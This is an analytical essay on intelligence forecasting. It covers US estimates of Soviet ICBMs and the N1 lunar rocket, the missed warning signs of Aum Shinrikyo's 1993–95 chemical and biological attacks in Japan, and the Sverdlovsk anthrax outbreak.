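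The Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers. One of its four reasons was that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But Soviet leaders had a motive to act boldly whether or not they had the missiles. According to the main text, Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

The agencies lowered their forecast for mid-1963 from 150–300 launchers to 75–125. The lower range turned out to be good, since the Soviets had 105 to 120 in operation on 1 October 1963. The Air Force's new forecast of about 250 was still about twice that number.

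### What Penkovsky added

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began secretly meeting British and American officers in London in April 1961. Gresham, in a popular magazine history, says that the agencies used some of his information in the September estimate. The released text does not name him, but it cites a "reliable clandestine source" who learned in 1960 or early 1961 that Soviet leaders wanted a less bulky ICBM with higher-energy fuel. It also cites clandestine evidence that Soviet field forces were pressing for medium-range missiles. Either report could have come from Penkovsky.

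Reports of this kind helped explain why the Soviets had deployed so few of the first missile. Neither included a number of launchers or a location, and Penkovsky could not have shown that the suspected areas were empty. His first meetings came about seven weeks before the June estimate, in which the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. It seems likely that the photographs and the test record were the main basis for the low number, and that his reports made it easier to accept.

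### Why capacity passed for a plan

Analysts could calculate how many missiles a factory could make or how many launchers crews could finish in a year, but not what the Soviet leaders had decided. When they lacked evidence about the decision, they assumed that a country with so much to gain from an early lead would use most of its capacity. The Soviets had instead chosen to concentrate on medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. In September 1961 the agencies counted 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, with many of the sites in a belt from the Baltic to Ukraine.

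In June 1961, the State Department's intelligence chief argued that an NIE should give the largest force the Soviets could have as well as the most probable one, because a president who saw only the probable range would not know what he could safely rule out. His own maximum of 200 launchers was far too high, but his format was sound because separate estimates make it harder to mistake the possible for the probable, as readers of the 500-missile calculation could easily do.

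The Air Force dissent would have been hard to disprove. In June 1961 the Air Force listed about 20 suspected areas in addition to the six where it thought the evidence was reasonably good. It added that if some of these proved to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". An analyst who reasons this way will not lower the estimate, however many suspected sites turn out to be empty.

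The services also had money at stake, one of several reasons institutions lean toward the worst case. At about this time the Air Force asked for 805 of its new Minuteman missiles by mid-1964, citing the Soviet ICBM threat. The Army, which competed for the same funds, recommended holding the number at 400 until a review was complete. The size of each service's estimate matched its interest. But the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, also had higher figures than the CIA in 1961. The Army and Navy had good technical arguments too. They pointed out, for example, that the Soviets normally built a trial launching site at the test range before or while they built operational ones, and that signs of one for the ICBM had not appeared there until 1960.

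The dispute became public because of the 1960 presidential election. John Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, accused the Eisenhower administration of allowing a missile gap to open. The estimates were top secret, but versions of the projections had reached newspapers and Congress, generally without the qualifications. Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap but would not publish the U-2 photographs, which covered too little of the Soviet Union to be conclusive. Kennedy's own administration then had to announce that the gap did not exist. The election gave politicians a reason to quote the highest forecasts, but it cannot have created them, since the 500-missile figure was almost three years old by then.

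### When the forecasts were too low

Many American critics of military spending concluded from the missile gap that their government always overestimated Soviet forces and was therefore in an arms race with itself. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this claim in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected the long-term predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers that secretaries of defense had made in their annual reports to Congress from 1962 on. He then compared the 51 predictions whose target dates had passed by mid-1972 with what the Soviets had deployed.

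Most predictions were ranges. The bottom of the range was never above the true number, the middle was above it twice, and even the top reached it only nine times. The table gives his results for each weapon. A ratio of 0.67 means the Soviets deployed about one and a half times as many weapons as the middle of the range.

| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
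| Number of predictions | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Middle of range too high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top of range too high | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average ratio of middle to actual | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Same ratio for new launchers only | 0.33 | 0.47 | Not given | Not given |

The last line is the most revealing because it tests how well American officials predicted decisions that the Soviets had yet to carry out. Wohlstetter removed launchers that already existed or were under construction from both the five-year forecasts and the results. Satellites could photograph these launchers, and officials predicted the completion of those already started to within about 3%. Beyond those launchers, the Soviets built three times as many ICBM launchers as the middle of the forecast range, and about twice as many submarine launchers.

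Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. Many also believed that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few cities, and that the Soviets agreed. In 1965, when the Soviets had about 200 ICBMs, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said there was no indication that they wanted a force as large as the American one. Between October 1966 and October 1967 their force grew from 340 launchers to 720, yet the Pentagon still expected them to slow down. Observers repeatedly took pauses in construction as a sign that the Soviets were finishing, when the cause may have been bad weather or preparation for a new model. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) counted 1,527 operational launchers as of 1 October 1972.

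He also argued that the missile gap applied only to ICBMs, because the agencies underestimated medium- and intermediate-range missiles by roughly as much as they overestimated ICBMs. The NIEs support the direction of this claim. In February 1960 the agencies expected 250 medium-range missile launchers in mid-1963. By September 1961 they expected 350 to 450 launchers in 1962 or 1963, including those for a new intermediate-range missile.

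Wohlstetter's figures begin in 1962, just after the correction, so they leave out the largest overestimate. His 51 predictions also amount to far fewer than 51 independent tests, because officials who believed the Soviets would stop at a few hundred missiles would repeat the same mistake every year and for several weapons. Both points weaken any claim that Americans usually underestimated, but his figures still count against the claim he set out to refute, that Americans always overestimated. Wohlstetter wrote that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes get it right.

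A defender of the critics could also object that Wohlstetter used a politician's predictions, since McNamara may have wanted low forecasts to hold down the services' demands. Wohlstetter answered that McNamara had said the top of his range was above the highest figure in the NIEs. If so, the NIEs would have done no better. Another objection is that Wohlstetter counted missiles and bombers without considering their quality, so his results cannot show whether officials exaggerated what Soviet weapons could do.

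Wohlstetter's own charts include an accurate forecast. In February 1962 officials predicted that the Soviets would have 350 to 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967, and the actual number was about 570. The worst underestimates of the ICBM force came later, although American intelligence was much better by then. Satellites could photograph a launcher as soon as the Soviets began to dig, about a year and a half before it was ready, but a five-year forecast still depended on guessing what Soviet leaders would decide.

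## Reading purpose from hardware: the Soviet crewed lunar program

In 1963 Soviet workers began building an enormous launch site at Tyuratam, the rocket range in Kazakhstan now known as Baikonur. American satellites photographed the work from the start, and when a rocket appeared there, CIA analysts measured its height to within about 3%. They had much more trouble determining the rocket's purpose. A rocket of that size could carry people to the Moon or put a very large space station into orbit, and in 1963 Soviet officials were talking about stations. After American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, Soviet spokesmen claimed their country had never meant to send anyone there. They kept to this story until 1989, when the Soviet press began to publish the history of the program.

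### A launch site without a declared purpose

In April 1961, a month before President Kennedy announced the American lunar program, the US intelligence agencies gave about 1969 as the earliest date for a Soviet landing. This was a guess. The agencies assumed the Soviets were planning a landing because it was an obvious goal, according to *The Moon in the crosshairs*, The Space Review's history of the CIA's watch on the program. Two years later Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, admitted that the board still had no evidence of a Soviet program, but he thought the chances were better than even that the Soviets would try to land before the Americans or soon after.

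In July 1963 Bernard Lovell, a British astronomer just back from the Soviet Union, wrote to NASA that Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told him the country had rejected a crewed lunar landing, at least for the time being, which was true.

The new construction was about two nautical miles from the pad that had launched Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin, and far from the missile silos, so photo-interpreters suspected a link with crewed spaceflight. In April 1964 they identified it as a launch site and named it Complex J. That year Sayre Stevens, a CIA analyst, argued in a draft report that the site was probably for a space station, because the builders showed no urgency and he saw little point in a lunar program that would finish second. His superiors published neither this report nor an earlier version from 1963. Stevens suspected that Albert Wheelon, who ran the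 CIA's science directorate, was protecting NASA's budget. Wheelon did not remember stepping in, but said he would have wanted to be very sure of an estimate that would affect national policy. Stevens conceded that his evidence was thin.

His conclusion may have been correct when he wrote it. Mark Wade, who annotated *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967* with information that later emerged from Soviet sources, explains that Soviet leaders authorised the N1 rocket in 1962 to launch a large space station. They decided to use it for a Moon landing only in August 1964, in secret, about a year after construction began. The new purpose required no immediate change at the site, so satellite photographs could not have shown it.

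### From the pad to the rocket

In early 1965 the main excavation was about 215 metres long, 150 wide and up to 42 deep. That January, the agencies estimated that the Soviets were developing a rocket with about 5 million pounds of thrust. By March 1967 they had raised the estimate to between 8 and 16 million, compared with 7.5 million for the Saturn V, the American Moon rocket. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 2)* suggests that the agencies had seen the exhaust holes in the pad and used them to work out the rocket's width.

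The analysts also made mistakes. When they saw the beginnings of a curved track between the assembly building and the pads, they concluded that the Soviets would move the rocket upright, as NASA moved the Saturn V. The Soviets moved it lying down, like all their earlier rockets.

In October 1965 CIA analysts used a Soviet document on construction costs to estimate the cost of Complex J at $300–360 million, 70–85% of the cost of the Saturn V's launch site. The American site took up slightly more than 2% of Apollo's $20 billion budget. Assuming that the Soviet share was 2–3%, the analysts estimated that the whole program would cost between $10 billion (300 million ÷ 0.03) and $18 billion (360 million ÷ 0.02). But they could not use this estimate as evidence that the Soviets had a program like Apollo, because they had assumed such a program in calculating it.

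In December 1967 satellites photographed the rocket on its pad. The CIA measured it at 335 feet, close to its real height of about 345. The rocket's presence on the pad was still weak evidence that a launch was near. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990), the Soviets spent 1968 preparing the first flight vehicle while crews hauled mock-ups to the pad to test its plumbing and wiring.

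By June 1969 the agencies had narrowed their thrust estimate to 12–14 million pounds and put the payload for Earth orbit at about 300,000 pounds. Wade gives the true thrust as 9.7 million pounds and the planned payload as 210,000. Wade's figures fall within the wide 1967 ranges but outside the narrower 1969 estimates. Forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb had also become more precise and less accurate over time.

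The size of the rocket was compatible with either a crewed lunar landing or a space station. A CIA advisory panel judged that the visible Soviet activity was "not inconsistent with a manned lunar landing program", according to CIA's *Conclusions Reached by Space Intelligence Panel*. That activity was also consistent with a space station, so it did little to distinguish between the two.

### Evidence that pointed to the Moon

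Better evidence came from flights the Soviets would have had little reason to make for a space station. From late 1967 they tried to send uncrewed spacecraft around the Moon on the Proton, a smaller rocket than the N1. CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of June 1969, *The Soviet Space Program*, describes what U.S. intelligence agencies learned by tracking these flights. In September 1968 Zond 5 flew around the Moon and landed in the Indian Ocean. Its deceleration peaked at 16 times the force of gravity, which the agencies thought undesirable for a crew but not intolerable. Two months later Zond 6 returned to the Soviet Union with a gentler re-entry that would have suited a crew. The agencies also found that the radio system the Soviets tested on these flights could carry voices.

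An automatic probe needs neither a gentle re-entry nor a voice link. In *The Moon Race Cover-Up* (*Reason*, 1979), the American space engineer James Oberg described another clue, a photograph from the Moscow press archives that apparently showed a Zond with a launch escape tower, which pulls a crew away from a failing rocket. Even so, the agencies wrote in June 1969 that they did not know whether the current Zond could carry a crew.

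Analysts also thought Zond was testing equipment for the landing, so they counted the frequent failures of its Proton rocket as a reason for the landing to slip. The Americans planned to use the same craft to circle the Moon and to carry astronauts on the landing mission, but the Soviets had separate programs for the two flights. The Proton may still have mattered to the landing, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that planners meant to launch the crew on a Proton and join them to the N1's payload in orbit. Wade, however, describes a landing plan that required only a single N1 launch.

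The cosmonauts' training and remarks also gave clues. Michael Collins, later an Apollo 11 astronaut, noticed that they were practising helicopter landings in 1967 and 1968, which American astronauts did only to prepare for landing on the Moon. At the Paris Air Show, the cosmonaut Pavel Belyayev told Collins and another astronaut that he expected to fly around the Moon fairly soon. In 1965 Vladimir Komarov told a Czech reporter that if the American date for a landing was "1969 + X", the Soviet one was "1969 + (X–1)". A CIA official quoted in The Space Review commented that this was probably the closest the Soviets would ever come to giving a date openly. Komarov's boast was weak evidence, since he had reason to make it whether or not it was true. The helicopter training was stronger evidence, because it took up time the cosmonauts needed for other things.

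Oberg went too far when he argued that a lunar landing was "the only rational possibility" for such a large rocket, since Soviet leaders had first approved the N1 to launch a space station. The agencies also expected the Soviets to use the rocket for a space station after the landing. The tests of 1970 and 1971 were much harder to explain without a planned landing. The Soviets put several uncrewed craft into Earth orbit and fired their engines in a sequence very similar to American tests of the lunar module, the craft that landed Apollo's astronauts.

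### The estimates beside the real schedule

The table compares four American estimates with what the Soviets had planned or done by then. The Soviet plans come mostly from Wade's notes.

| Date | American judgement | Soviet plans and events |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | A landing ahead of Apollo is "probably" not a Soviet objective | Leaders had decided in August 1964 to land in 1967 or 1968 |
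| March 1967 | Earliest landing mid-to-late 1969; most likely 1970–71 | The government approved a plan that week for a first N1 flight in March 1968 and a landing in late 1969 at the earliest |
| April 1968 | Earliest landing late 1970; most likely 1972 | Managers had realised by March that they could not land before 1970 |
| June 1969 | No landing likely before 1972, though late 1971 is possible; the rocket "has not been flown" | The N1 had failed in flight on 21 February |

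The agencies correctly judged that the Soviets were unlikely to land first, which mattered most to NASA. But in 1965 they wrongly concluded that the Soviets were not racing Apollo, because they assumed a country in the race would have started earlier and moved faster. Soviet leaders had started late and still hoped to win.

The agencies did not need to know the Soviet schedule to arrive at a similar date. In their estimate, they expected the pad to be ready in about mid-1968 and allowed at least a year for test flights, which gives mid-1969. This explains the 1967 dates more simply than Wade's conclusion that the CIA was up to date with Soviet plans. All the agencies' most likely dates were too early, since the Soviets never landed anyone.

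### The launch that nobody saw

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, followed the ships that the Soviets used to track their spacecraft. When these ships took up position in February 1969, the NSA expected a lunar flight on about the 21st or 22nd. On 21 February it reported that the Soviets had apparently postponed the flight. The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 1)* explains that they had launched two rockets. A Proton carrying a lunar rover failed on 19 February, and the first N1 failed on 21 February after about a minute of flight, before it had climbed high enough for American stations in Turkey to detect it.

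An NSA analyst wrote that a rocket might have flown and failed very early, which was true of the Proton. The released text of the June estimate does not mention this possibility. The agencies wrote that there was "no evidence that the program is experiencing major technical difficulties". The second N1 exploded two weeks later, on 3 July, and wrecked its launch pad.

This time the Americans noticed quickly. Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* quotes the President's intelligence brief of 5 July, which reported on a "major Soviet unmanned space launch toward the moon" two days earlier. But the agencies did not see the damage until mid-August, when they received satellite film taken on 3 August. One of the pad's two lightning towers had fallen, and the grilles over its flame trenches had collapsed. In The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*, Stevens recalls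 that interpreters then searched further from the pad and found wreckage from another launch, but could not date it. But the same journal's account of the February launches says that satellites detected no debris because it was too scattered. Stevens was speaking 34 years later, so he may have misremembered.

### Whether intelligence sent Apollo 8 to the Moon

In December 1968 NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on Apollo 8, only the second crewed Apollo flight. NASA had planned to test the lunar module in Earth orbit first. Samuel Phillips, the program's director, recalls in *The Shakedown Cruises* that by early August he did not expect the module to be ready before March 1969. George Low, the spacecraft manager, then proposed going to the Moon without the module.

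Frank Borman, who commanded the flight, remembered a different reason. He wrote in 1988 that Deke Slayton, the head of the astronaut office, had told him the CIA expected a Soviet flight around the Moon before the end of 1968. The Space Review's *Spooky Apollo* (2018) cites an October 1968 memo in which Carl Duckett, a CIA deputy director, wrote that the likely American flight was "a result" of the agency's support to NASA. NASA's *50 years ago, on the way to the Moon* also says Soviet test missions "likely played a role".

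The written evidence favours Low's schedule as the reason for the decision. Borman did not make it, and Slayton's memoir gives only the schedule as the reason. Duckett was describing his own staff's achievements. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* notes that neither NASA's records nor Low's diary mentions Soviet plans. Secret intelligence would not appear in unclassified files, but newspapers had covered the Zond flights, so officials could have mentioned those flights. In its estimate from that April, the CIA also thought a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon more likely in 1969 than in 1968.

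The Space Review concludes that Soviet efforts played no direct role. This seems right about Low's proposal but too confident about its approval. NASA gave final approval only after Apollo 7 flew in October, and by then Zond 5 had been around the Moon. According to Air & Space Magazine's *To Boldly Go*, the CIA regularly briefed NASA's administrator, James Webb, on Soviet plans for a lunar flight that year. It also describes an instruction to destroy a memo, apparently about Low's idea, after it was read, so the surviving files may be incomplete. NASA probably would have made the flight without Soviet competition, but the competition may have made the risk easier to accept.

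If the CIA did give the warning Borman remembered, it was mistaken. Soviet diaries published later show that managers wanted at least two more uncrewed Zond tests before sending a crew.

Intelligence had a clearer effect on NASA's budget. Webb told Congress about the big Soviet rocket several times between 1966 and 1968, and his statements closely followed new intelligence reports. The Space Review found no evidence that the reports led NASA to speed up the landing program.

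### Public commentators and the Soviet denial

After Apollo 11, Soviet spokesmen said that they had always planned to explore the Moon with robots, which were cheaper and put nobody at risk. Many Western commentators believed them. In 1974 the American newsreader Walter Cronkite told his audience that "the Russians were never in the race at all". According to the book *Journey to Tranquility* (1969), there had been no race, because the Soviets were plainly in no hurry to reach the Moon in 1963. That was a fair description of Soviet policy in 1963, but the policy changed the following year.

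Oberg argued that people believed the Soviet denial of a race to the Moon because it suited them. Critics of Apollo's cost could say that the race had been a fraud, and conservatives could say that Soviet engineers were incapable of competing. The denial should have changed few minds, since a government that had lost the race had as much reason to deny it as one that had never entered.

In 1979, Oberg based his case on cosmonauts' remarks, published photographs, the flight paths of Soviet satellites, and a CIA official's public confirmation in 1976 that several giant rockets had failed. He was right about the program, although he did not know about the February 1969 launch and dated the first failure to June. He acknowledged that his evidence that the Soviets had tried to land on the Moon was less certain than his evidence that they had tried to fly around it.

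### What satellites could not photograph

The disclosures that began in 1989 explained why the Soviets had been so slow. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a long fight between rival design bureaus. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev gave the flight around the Moon to Vladimir Chelomey and the landing to Sergei Korolev, but Korolev tried to take over both. Khrushchev fell from power that October. Korolev won control of both projects in late 1965 and died a few months later. Valentin Glushko, who ran the main engine bureau, disagreed with Korolev's successor, Vasily Mishin, about which fuels to use, and Glushko's refusal to cooperate delayed the N1 rocket. The leadership did not give the whole lunar program final approval until February 1967, almost six years after Kennedy announced the American one.

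The program was also short of money because it competed with military space stations and other projects. In 1969 American agencies judged that the Soviets could not afford to do everything they were technically able to do. But the agencies expected the lunar landing to have priority over a very large space station, and they could not tell how much the shortage was slowing the work.

A half-finished pad looks the same in a photograph whether its owners have chosen a slow pace, run out of money or are waiting for engines from an uncooperative bureau. Intercepted messages or a human source might have revealed the reason, but David Doyle, one of the photo-interpreters, said he never heard of a CIA source at the launch site. Without knowing the reason, many outsiders assumed the Soviets were determined. In a thesis on American views of the Soviet space program, Ellis argues that secrecy largely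 hid the program's duplication and infighting, and that Americans instead imagined a frenzied effort to overtake the United States.

The N1 flew twice more, in 1971 and 1972, and failed both times. By 1974 Mishin's engineers had two improved rockets ready and hoped to clear the N1 for crewed lunar expeditions from 1975. But in 1974 Glushko replaced Mishin and cancelled the N1, on his first day in office according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

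## Finding small programs: Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons

The Soviet Moon program needed a launch site that satellites could photograph, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that made nerve gas in the 1990s, worked in an office building, a rural compound and an Australian sheep station. The group's leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted the end of the world and later decided that his followers should hasten it. On 20 March 1995 they released the nerve gas sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 12 people, or 14 counting later deaths, and injuring about 5,500.

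Much of what outsiders know about the case comes from two inquiries. Seven months after the attack, staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), based on interviews with officials, sellers and former members. Later, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) drew on interviews with the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row.

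### Why the usual methods fail

Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that about a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks. Other members staffed the production buildings, often without knowing what the buildings were for.

Rudolf Peierls looked for a German bomb project by checking whether well-known physicists had stopped teaching. The head of Aum's biological work had been only a doctoral student in virology, so readers of scientific journals would not have noticed his absence.

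A material balance would have worked no better. Manufacturers also use the ingredients of nerve agents to make plastics and process food, according to testimony in the US Congress' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996). If, for example, a country's industry used 10,000 tons of such a chemical a year and the statistics were accurate to 1%, an analyst working from national totals would not notice a group that took 50 tons. Aerial photographs would have shown an ordinary eight-storey building in a residential part of Tokyo.

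All these methods also work best when the analyst already knows where to look. The CIA had located the Soviet enrichment plant in the Urals before Charles Reeves estimated its power supply. Japan had about 200,000 recognised religious groups, and the difficulty was picking out the one that was making weapons. Software research, which produces no fumes and requires no chemical orders, can leave even fewer traces.

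### What outsiders noticed before March 1995

People outside the cult noticed a good deal, but each of them saw only a small part of it.

| Date | Signal | Who held it | Why it stayed separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer for the cult's opponents vanished with his wife and baby; a cult badge lay in their home | Kanagawa police | They did not investigate the cult's part in it |
| June–July 1993 | Foul smells and mist came from the Tokyo headquarters | Local environment officials and police | They looked for a health hazard and found none |
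| August 1993 | The cult tried to buy a laser measuring system | An American company and export officials | The sale fell through |
| September 1993 | Cult members flew to Perth with chemicals and gas masks | Australian customs and police | The court case concerned dangerous goods on an aircraft |
| April 1994 | Asahara spoke of sarin in a sermon | His audience, and Kanagawa police, whom lawyers had told | The police did not act |
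| June 1994 | Sarin killed seven people in Matsumoto | Nagano police | They suspected a local resident |
| July 1994 | A strange smell spread from the cult's compound | Yamanashi police | The cult refused them entry |
| November 1994 | Soil near the compound contained a residue of sarin | Japanese police, and newspaper readers from January 1995 | Police forces were slow to pool what they knew |

The smells were the earliest physical trace of the weapons work. On 29 June 1993 five residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained about them to the local authority. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, count 41 complaints the next day and 118 on 1 July, when neighbours also saw mist coming from the roof of Aum's headquarters. The cult refused to let officials inside, so they sampled the air and watched the building, but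 found no obvious danger to health. They also photographed the mist, and the paper reproduces the pictures.

The cult was spraying anthrax bacteria. Bleek writes that police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Takahashi and colleagues describe tests done from 1999 to 2001 on one surviving liquid sample. Officials were treating the incident as an odor problem, and a laboratory finds anthrax only if somebody thinks to test for it.

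A Journeyman documentary is harsher, claiming that residents took a thousand photographs over several months and that inspectors waited two weeks to follow up complaints, by which time the cult had removed the evidence. The daily record shows that officials responded immediately, so any delay was probably in getting inside.

### Buyers who would not explain themselves

The cult bought equipment through companies whose names did not mention it, mainly one called Maha Posya. In early 1995 a member ordering gas masks asked the American supplier to make out the order to Maha Posya, because that would make customs easier.

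Some sellers became suspicious anyway. In August 1993 Zygo, a Connecticut company, had prepared a quote of about $103,000 for the laser system, which could measure plutonium parts as well as lenses. Zygo contacted the export authorities and did not complete the sale. In March 1995 staff at Hobart, a laser maker in California, met a cult representative but could not find out why he wanted a $450,000 welding machine. Neither company had reason to know about the other's dealings with the cult. American export rules were of little help because they restricted sales to particular countries, and Japan was not one of them.

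Aum's money transfers also left a trace. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites Japanese press reports, based on police sources, that Maha Posya sent about $25 million to Taiwan between April 1993 and March 1995. Japanese law required the company to report large transfers, and it reported them as payments for computer parts, but police found bills for only $1 million of parts. Anyone with both the transfer reports and the bills could have calculated the gap of roughly $24 million, as in a material balance. But the reports themselves looked ordinary, so an official would have needed another reason to ask for the bills.

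### The sheep station

In April 1993 three cult members toured remote farms in Western Australia with an estate agent but were evasive with the agent about what they needed. That June the cult used a front company to buy Banjawarn, a 500,000-acre station about 375 miles from Perth, for roughly $400,000. Two members asked a local geologist what a ship would cost and said they wanted to export uranium ore in drums.

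Asahara arrived in September with 24 followers, and the group had paid over $20,000 in excess baggage fees. Customs officers searched the whole party and found chemicals, including acid in containers marked as hand soap. Two members pleaded guilty, claimed the acid was for gold mining, and paid fines of about $1,750 each. Both were later arrested over the subway attack.

The Australians acted on their suspicions more than most. When Asahara applied to return in October, the immigration department used police information to refuse visas to him and many of his followers. But two other members got visas that month and lived at the station until April 1994.

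The cult sold Banjawarn at a loss soon after the Matsumoto attack. In March 1995, after news of the Tokyo subway attack, the new owners called the police, who found chemicals almost identical to those in the luggage. Laboratories found traces of sarin's breakdown products in soil and wool collected around 29 dead sheep. These traces could have revealed the nerve gas program before it killed anybody, but nobody who knew about the customs case had reason to take samples there.

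### Matsumoto and the residue in the soil

On the night of 27 June 1994, cult members released sarin from a truck in a residential district of Matsumoto. Seven people died, an eighth died years later, and about 500 others fell ill. Police suspected a local man because he kept chemicals at home, though nobody could have made sarin from them.

The location was a better clue than the chemicals. The truck had stood within 30 feet of a dormitory where three judges lived, and all three fell ill. They had been due to rule on 19 July in a land case against Aum Shinrikyo. A detective who listed everyone with a motive to harm the people living nearest the release would have reached the cult quickly. This is easier to see in hindsight, because the police first suspected an accident with garden chemicals and so had no reason to look for a motive.

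On 9 July a strong smell spread over farmland near the cult's compound in Yamanashi, the prefecture next to Nagano. People said it had killed plants. In November, soil from the area contained a breakdown product of sarin. This residue was much stronger evidence than the smells, because sarin has no ordinary use. It also connected the compound to the kind of attack that Nagano police were investigating.

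Japanese newspapers reported the finding in January 1995. The same month Kyle Olson, an American analyst, attributed the Matsumoto attack to unnamed terrorists, called it a dry run and predicted that the next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway. Other commentators hinted that Aum was responsible for Matsumoto but did not predict the target of the next attack. However, the Senate staff picked out Olson's forecast after it had come true and did not say how many other forecasts had failed.

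### Why nobody put the signals together

Japanese officials were reluctant to investigate a religion. Asahara's group became an official religious corporation in August 1989, under a post-war law that protected believers from the kind of interference they had suffered under the imperial government. The law barred the authorities from investigating a group's "religious activities or doctrine", which officials interpreted very broadly. Police could still investigate crimes, but cult experts and officials told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this was difficult if not impossible in practice. The cult killed the lawyer and his family three months after becoming a religious corporation.

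The law is only part of the explanation. The police could have pursued that case as an ordinary kidnapping, and in 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a land purchase without knowing that chemical weapons buildings were going up on the land.

Japan's police are also divided by prefecture. The lawyer disappeared in Kanagawa, the attack took place in Nagano, the compound was in Yamanashi and the headquarters was in Tokyo. Complaints about other cult crimes went to police as far away as Miyazaki, in the south. ICT's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo* notes that Tokyo's police began a serious investigation only in early 1995, despite years of press coverage.

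Foreign agencies also missed the program. Aum had had an office in New York since 1987, and a Russian parliamentary committee later estimated that it had 35,000 followers in Russia. It had published predictions of war with the United States and bought a military helicopter from Russia. But a senior American law enforcement official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the cult's members "weren't on our radar screen". Intelligence agencies watched governments and known terrorist groups, so they overlooked a religious sect in a friendly country.

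This division could hide a program that the signals would reveal together. Suppose that one of Japan's 200,000 religious groups was making nerve gas, and that each of five signals was 20 times as probable from that group as from an ordinary one. An official who held one signal would put the chance that it came from the dangerous group at about 1 in 10,000 (20 in 200,000), and would reasonably go back to other work. Someone who held all five would multiply the five factors of 20 to get 3.2 million. The odds would then be 3.2 million to 200,000, or 16 to 1, which is a chance of about 94%.

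The real signals were less independent than this. A cult making illegal drugs would also have bought chemicals, hidden behind front companies and annoyed its neighbours with fumes, and in September 1994 lawyers told police that Aum was giving recruits a drug like LSD. Drug production was therefore a good explanation for much of the list, but it could not explain the residue in the soil, so that finding should have counted for more than several further complaints about smells.

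### What a correct estimate would have said

The biological program looked much bigger than it was. Danzig and colleagues estimate from members' accounts that the cult produced 450 metric tons of liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin, a powerful poison. In 1990 members sprayed some of it from trucks near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. The cult used a harmless strain in its anthrax attack at Kameido. In *Molecular investigation of the Aum Shinrikyo anthrax release in Kameido, Japan*, Keim, Smith and colleagues (2001) matched surviving spores to a strain that Japanese vets used as an animal vaccine.

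An analyst who measured the cult's tanks and assumed they held a working weapon would have predicted an enormous death toll. The actual toll was zero, so the error factor would be undefined.

A correct estimate in the summer of 1993 would have assessed the group's purpose separately from its capability. It would have said that the group meant to kill large numbers of people, had already tried more than once, and would probably keep trying by other means, but that its biological material was harmless. Prompt testing of the Kameido samples would have supported all of this. The vaccine strain suggested that the group lacked a working biological weapon, but also that it intended harm, since a religious group has no good reason to spray any kind of anthrax from a roof. An agency that reported only that the material was harmless would have been accurate but would have left its readers unprepared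 for the Matsumoto attack a year later.

The estimate would also have needed to treat the chemical work as more dangerous than the biological work. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's argument that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists because biological work depends more on practical laboratory experience.

Bleek concludes that failed attacks may be a warning of later, more successful ones. The Aum case fits, but it is only one case, and groups that failed and gave up are less likely to have been noticed, so nobody knows how often a failed attempt leads to a successful one. A failed attempt is still a strong reason to investigate, because the burden of an investigation is small compared with the harm the subway attack did.

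Even now the record is incomplete. According to *Anthrax revisited*, a review article, Japanese authorities uncovered only a small fragment of the cult's program.

Acting on a partial estimate had mixed results. After the arrests of 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons buildings, and it did not resume the biological work until 1992. After the smell of July 1994, it destroyed the truck it had used in Matsumoto. The Senate staff reported a theory that losing the truck forced the cult to use a cruder method in Tokyo, which may have saved many lives. But in March 1995 Asahara learned that police were about to search the cult's buildings for a kidnapped notary, and the Senate staff found evidence that he ordered the subway attack to disrupt the search. The kidnapping investigation led police to the weapons a few days after the attack.

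### The Soviet biological program

Size alone would not have made such a program easy to find. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty banning them, and outsiders greatly underestimated it. Much of the work went on in institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines, using equipment that a real vaccine factory would also need, so a satellite photograph could not show whether a site was a weapons plant or a vaccine factory.

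In April 1979 dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, so some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the argument lasted more than a decade. After the Soviet Union collapsed, visiting scientists worked out where the victims had been in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, a pattern that contaminated meat would not produce.

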